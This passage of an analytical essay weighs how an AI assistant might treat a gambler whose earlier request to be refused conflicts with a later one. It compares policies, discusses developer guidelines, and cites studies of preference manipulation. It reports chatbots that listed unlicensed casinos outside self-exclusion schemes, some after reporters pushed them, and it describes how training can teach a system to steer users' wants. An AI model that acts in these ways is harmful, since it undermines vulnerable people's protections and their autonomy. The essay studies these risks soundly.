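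In Noor's theory, a week's wait may be too short, because the prospect of being able to bet can still tempt a gambler a week ahead. The second gambler in the earlier example would ask for release if the wait were one week, but not if it were two. The right delay depends on how quickly her temptation fades, and someone who underestimates her own temptation will choose a delay that is too short.

A delay also does not protect a woman who is relapsing if she learns to plan around it by asking every Friday to be released the following Friday. A woman who has changed her mind usually misses only one evening, and the assistant adjusts to her new circumstances within a week. That wait is acceptable for betting but not for food or medicine, where a week can be dangerous.

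Finally, the assistant could treat both requests as evidence and ask her what has changed. It helps if her debts are paid and it is her sister's birthday, but refuses if she wants to win back what she lost on Tuesday. No other policy can both protect her on a bad Friday and respond to new circumstances the same evening. But the assistant has to ask when her judgment is most in doubt, and she will soon learn which answers work. The policy is most likely to fail a relapsing woman who argues well, and the assistant may wrongly refuse an honest one who can't explain why she feels differently.

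The choice depends on how many of the women asking are relapsing and how many have changed their minds, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 100 women gave the Sunday instruction and then made the Friday request. Helping a woman who is relapsing causes her 10 units of harm. For a woman who has changed her mind, a refusal causes 4 units and a week's wait causes 1. The wait leads 80% of relapsing women to drop the request. A question leads 50% of them to drop it, but also turns away 10% of the women who have changed their minds.

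| Policy | Total harm if 70 are relapsing and 30 have changed their minds | Total harm if 20 are relapsing and 80 have changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest request | 700 | 200 |
| Enforce the earlier instruction | 120 | 320 |
| Help after an agreed week | 170 | 120 |
| Ask, then decide | 362 | 132 |

Enforcement does the least harm when most of the women are relapsing, and the delay does the least when most have changed their minds. The delay is close to best in both columns, so it looks like a reasonable default for an assistant that can't tell who is relapsing. Other numbers could change the ranking, especially if few women would drop the request during the wait. The ranking also assumes that wrongly helping is the worse error. If a woman with anorexia had told the assistant never to suggest a meal and she later asked for one, wrongly refusing her could do far more harm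 than wrongly helping, so the assistant should answer her at once.

Many of the questions would be more useful on Sunday than on Friday. On Sunday, the assistant could ask what counts as help with betting, how long she wants the wait to be, and what would be a good reason to end the arrangement early. On Friday, it could show her what she wrote.

### What chatbots have done when people ask for a way around exclusion

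Journalists have tested whether chatbots send people to gambling sites that exclusion registers don't cover. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes two weeks of tests by the news organization Investigate Europe. Reporters in ten European countries prompted the national-language versions of seven chatbots. Some prompts asked for the casinos with the biggest bonuses, and others for sites that don't require proof of age. The chatbots recommended sites without a European license in three quarters of their replies.

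When reporters asked for the top ten online casinos "not on Gamstop," all seven chatbots recommended sites that might get around the British self-exclusion register. Grok, Meta AI and Gemini named unlicensed operators in every country when reporters asked for sites outside exclusion schemes or without identity checks. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming such operators. Some chatbots gave warnings with their lists. OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behavior and had offered lawful alternatives. But Peigné and Portocarrero describe ChatGPT listing casinos outside Gamstop while telling players to do their own safety checks.

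Investigate Europe ran the British tests with *The Guardian*, giving five of the chatbots six prompts about unlicensed casinos. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*, reporters could push all five into recommending illegal operators, and Meta AI called Gamstop's restrictions "a real pain."

A request for a casino outside Gamstop strongly suggests that the user has excluded herself, since most other people can use a licensed site. She may instead want to avoid identity checks or betting limits, but the chatbot has enough reason to ask whether she has self-excluded before listing any casinos. In a survey of 1,007 online gamblers by the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, 9% had signed up to Gamstop at some point, rising to 38% among those with the most severe gambling problems. Self-excluded people in the regulator's focus groups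 had often continued to gamble.

An excluded gambler might also end up on an unlicensed site without trying to get around the exclusion. When reporters in Greece asked only for good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT promoted ten casinos, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames the training data, saying that illegal operators fill the internet with promotional pages that the models learn from.

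The tests show what chatbots recommend, but not how many excluded gamblers ask or what they do with the answers. The results date from early 2026, so they may not hold for newer models. The prompts that Peigné and Portocarrero describe contain no earlier instruction from the user to refuse. To test the Friday case directly, researchers would have to add that instruction and vary how long ago the user gave it.

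### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI organized the October 2026 version around five values. The foundational one is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within what developers allow.

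This chain of command ranks instructions from different people, but the gambler gave both instructions herself. OpenAI also doesn't want its models to settle conflicts between instructions by judging what is good for people in general. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that training them to do so would make the company an arbiter of morality on a very broad scale.

The new Spec comes closest to the Friday case in a passage on reflection, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, it can point out that she may later regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual view "as a decision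 the user has already made."

That rule fits a user who has never mentioned gambling before. If the assistant predicts that she will regret the bet, it should tell her so and let her choose. The woman on the register made a decision on Sunday, so an assistant that refuses her isn't relying only on a prediction that she will be grateful on Saturday. OpenAI's passage therefore counts against overruling people for their own good, but not clearly against keeping an agreement with them.

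Under the Spec's new guidance, a model can use context, including memories of earlier conversations, to understand what a user wants. By Mowshowitz's account, it shouldn't use that context to override the details of a request. This seems to favor the Friday request if Sunday's instruction is only background, but less so if she explicitly said it should apply to later requests. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who contradicts her own standing instruction would be a better example.

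She can, however, use the chain of command to make the arrangement firmer. If a charity that supports gamblers built an app on the model and told it never to help with betting, she could choose that app. The model would then follow the charity's instruction even when she contradicted it on Friday, though she could still open another chatbot.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a different kind of document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It describes what Claude should consider when a user asks for help, including her immediate desires, the deeper goals behind them, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her wellbeing. Claude should give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests," but "without being paternalistic." In the document's example about autonomy, a user asks Claude to fix a bug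 in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should then fix the bug her way.

If the gambler had said nothing on Sunday, that example would suggest that the assistant express concern on Friday and then respect her choice. Because she told it on Sunday to refuse, respect for her autonomy supports both refusing and complying. Concern for her long-term flourishing probably favors refusing, and she can hardly call that paternalistic when she asked for it. But if she gave the instruction only because her husband was in the room, it never expressed her own choice.

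Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, partly because rules can't anticipate every situation. They make an exception where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation." They are discussing Claude's behavior in general, but the point applies to an assistant that reconsiders a user's self-exclusion every Friday. The user then has a reason to keep arguing until it gives in, which she wouldn't have if it always kept to an agreed delay.

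Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's statement that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

### When the assistant changes what she wants

An assistant that helps people reflect can also change their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers assume that preferences stay fixed. In the paper's model, each of the system's actions can affect both how satisfied a person is and what she will want next. If developers score the system by how satisfied she is at the time, it can raise its score by giving her what she wants or by steering her toward wants that are easier to satisfy. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the system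 can learn to steer her even if nobody intends it to.

Suppose that before a conversation she would rate a year with betting available at 5 and a year of exclusion at −10. The assistant spends Sunday evening going through her losses with her, and afterward she rates exclusion at 20. Training that scores outcomes by her later preferences would favor persuading her, which scores 20, over leaving her alone, which scores 5. Persuading her scores −10 by her original preferences. If the assistant could instead convince her that she can handle small bets, and this left her rating a year of betting at 30, the same training would favor that.

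Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of judging a system when preferences can change. All of them either risked unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. For example, judging the assistant only by her original preferences removes the reward for manipulating her, but it also penalizes the assistant if she changes her mind because it truthfully told her how much she had lost since January. If the assistant does only what is acceptable under both her earlier and later preferences, it avoids choosing between them, but in this example it couldn't encourage her to join the register.

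An AI system that encourages people to bind themselves will find it especially hard to judge whether it was right, because binding them can change the evidence about what they want. Once a gambler has joined a self-exclusion register, she places fewer of the bets that might have shown that she enjoys gambling. Exclusion may also weaken her habit, as cutting phone use did in the trial by Allcott and colleagues. If she is grateful a year later, the exclusion may have produced some of her gratitude. Her gratitude is still some evidence, since another year of betting would have shaped her preferences too. But it is weaker evidence that the system was right to persuade her than the same gratitude from a woman who found the register herself.

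Developers should avoid rewarding an assistant for sign-ups, renewals or thanks. Many gym members accepted both a contract to go more often and a contract to go less often, and an assistant could repeat such offers every day to someone it knows well. It could still answer questions about exclusion and describe the terms accurately, including how to leave. To test whether raising exclusion helps people, a developer could have the assistant mention it to a random half of its users who gamble, then compare the two halves' debts and gambling problems as well as how many joined a register.

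### Asking people what they value

Some researchers think this influence should be developers' main concern in alignment. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish a user's short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to her identity, and abstract values, all of which can change as she uses an AI system. They want developers to regulate how systems influence these changes, so that users' values develop without manipulation and in ways the users would endorse on reflection. But a persuasive assistant may also change what a user endorses on reflection. Her approval is more convincing if it lasts after she has talked to people who disagree with the assistant.

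An assistant can influence a user just by asking her a question. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people favored a medical treatment more when they read its survival rates than when they read the equivalent death rates. An assistant that asks "Do you want to protect your savings?" will probably get more people to restrict themselves than one that asks "Do you want me to refuse you for a year?" Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that making a choice can change a person's preferences, most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. An ambivalent gambler who has to answer may come to believe whatever answer she happened to give.

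Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to relying on preferences at all. A ranking of options can reflect a value, an addiction, an impulse or pressure from someone else. Economists try to remove the distorted choices, but Edelman and colleagues point out, much as Bernheim and Rangel did, that the ranking doesn't show which ones those are. They also criticize guidance written as plain text, such as the Model Spec, because vague principles can fail in new situations. In the gambler's case, for example, respect for human agency could support either of her requests.

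One proposal, "thick models of value," would record why something matters to a person and how it connects to other things she cares about. In one example, a user asks about health, and the assistant learns that she means vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

An assistant following this approach would ask the gambler on Sunday why she wants the exclusion. She might say that she needs the money for her daughter's education, and that she likes Fridays because she sees her sister. On Friday the assistant could then suggest an evening at the races without betting, which would give her most of what she wanted from both requests. Her reasons would also help it recognize when circumstances had changed. If she has paid the school fees, the assistant can ask whether she still wants the restriction, but if she has only had a good week at work, her original reason still applies.

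A user may not have told the assistant her real reasons for a request, or she may not know them. Edelman and colleagues also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Researchers could test whether recording reasons helps by having an assistant record them for some users and record only instructions for others. Some weeks after a user asked for release, the researchers could ask her, without the assistant present, whether it had handled her request well.
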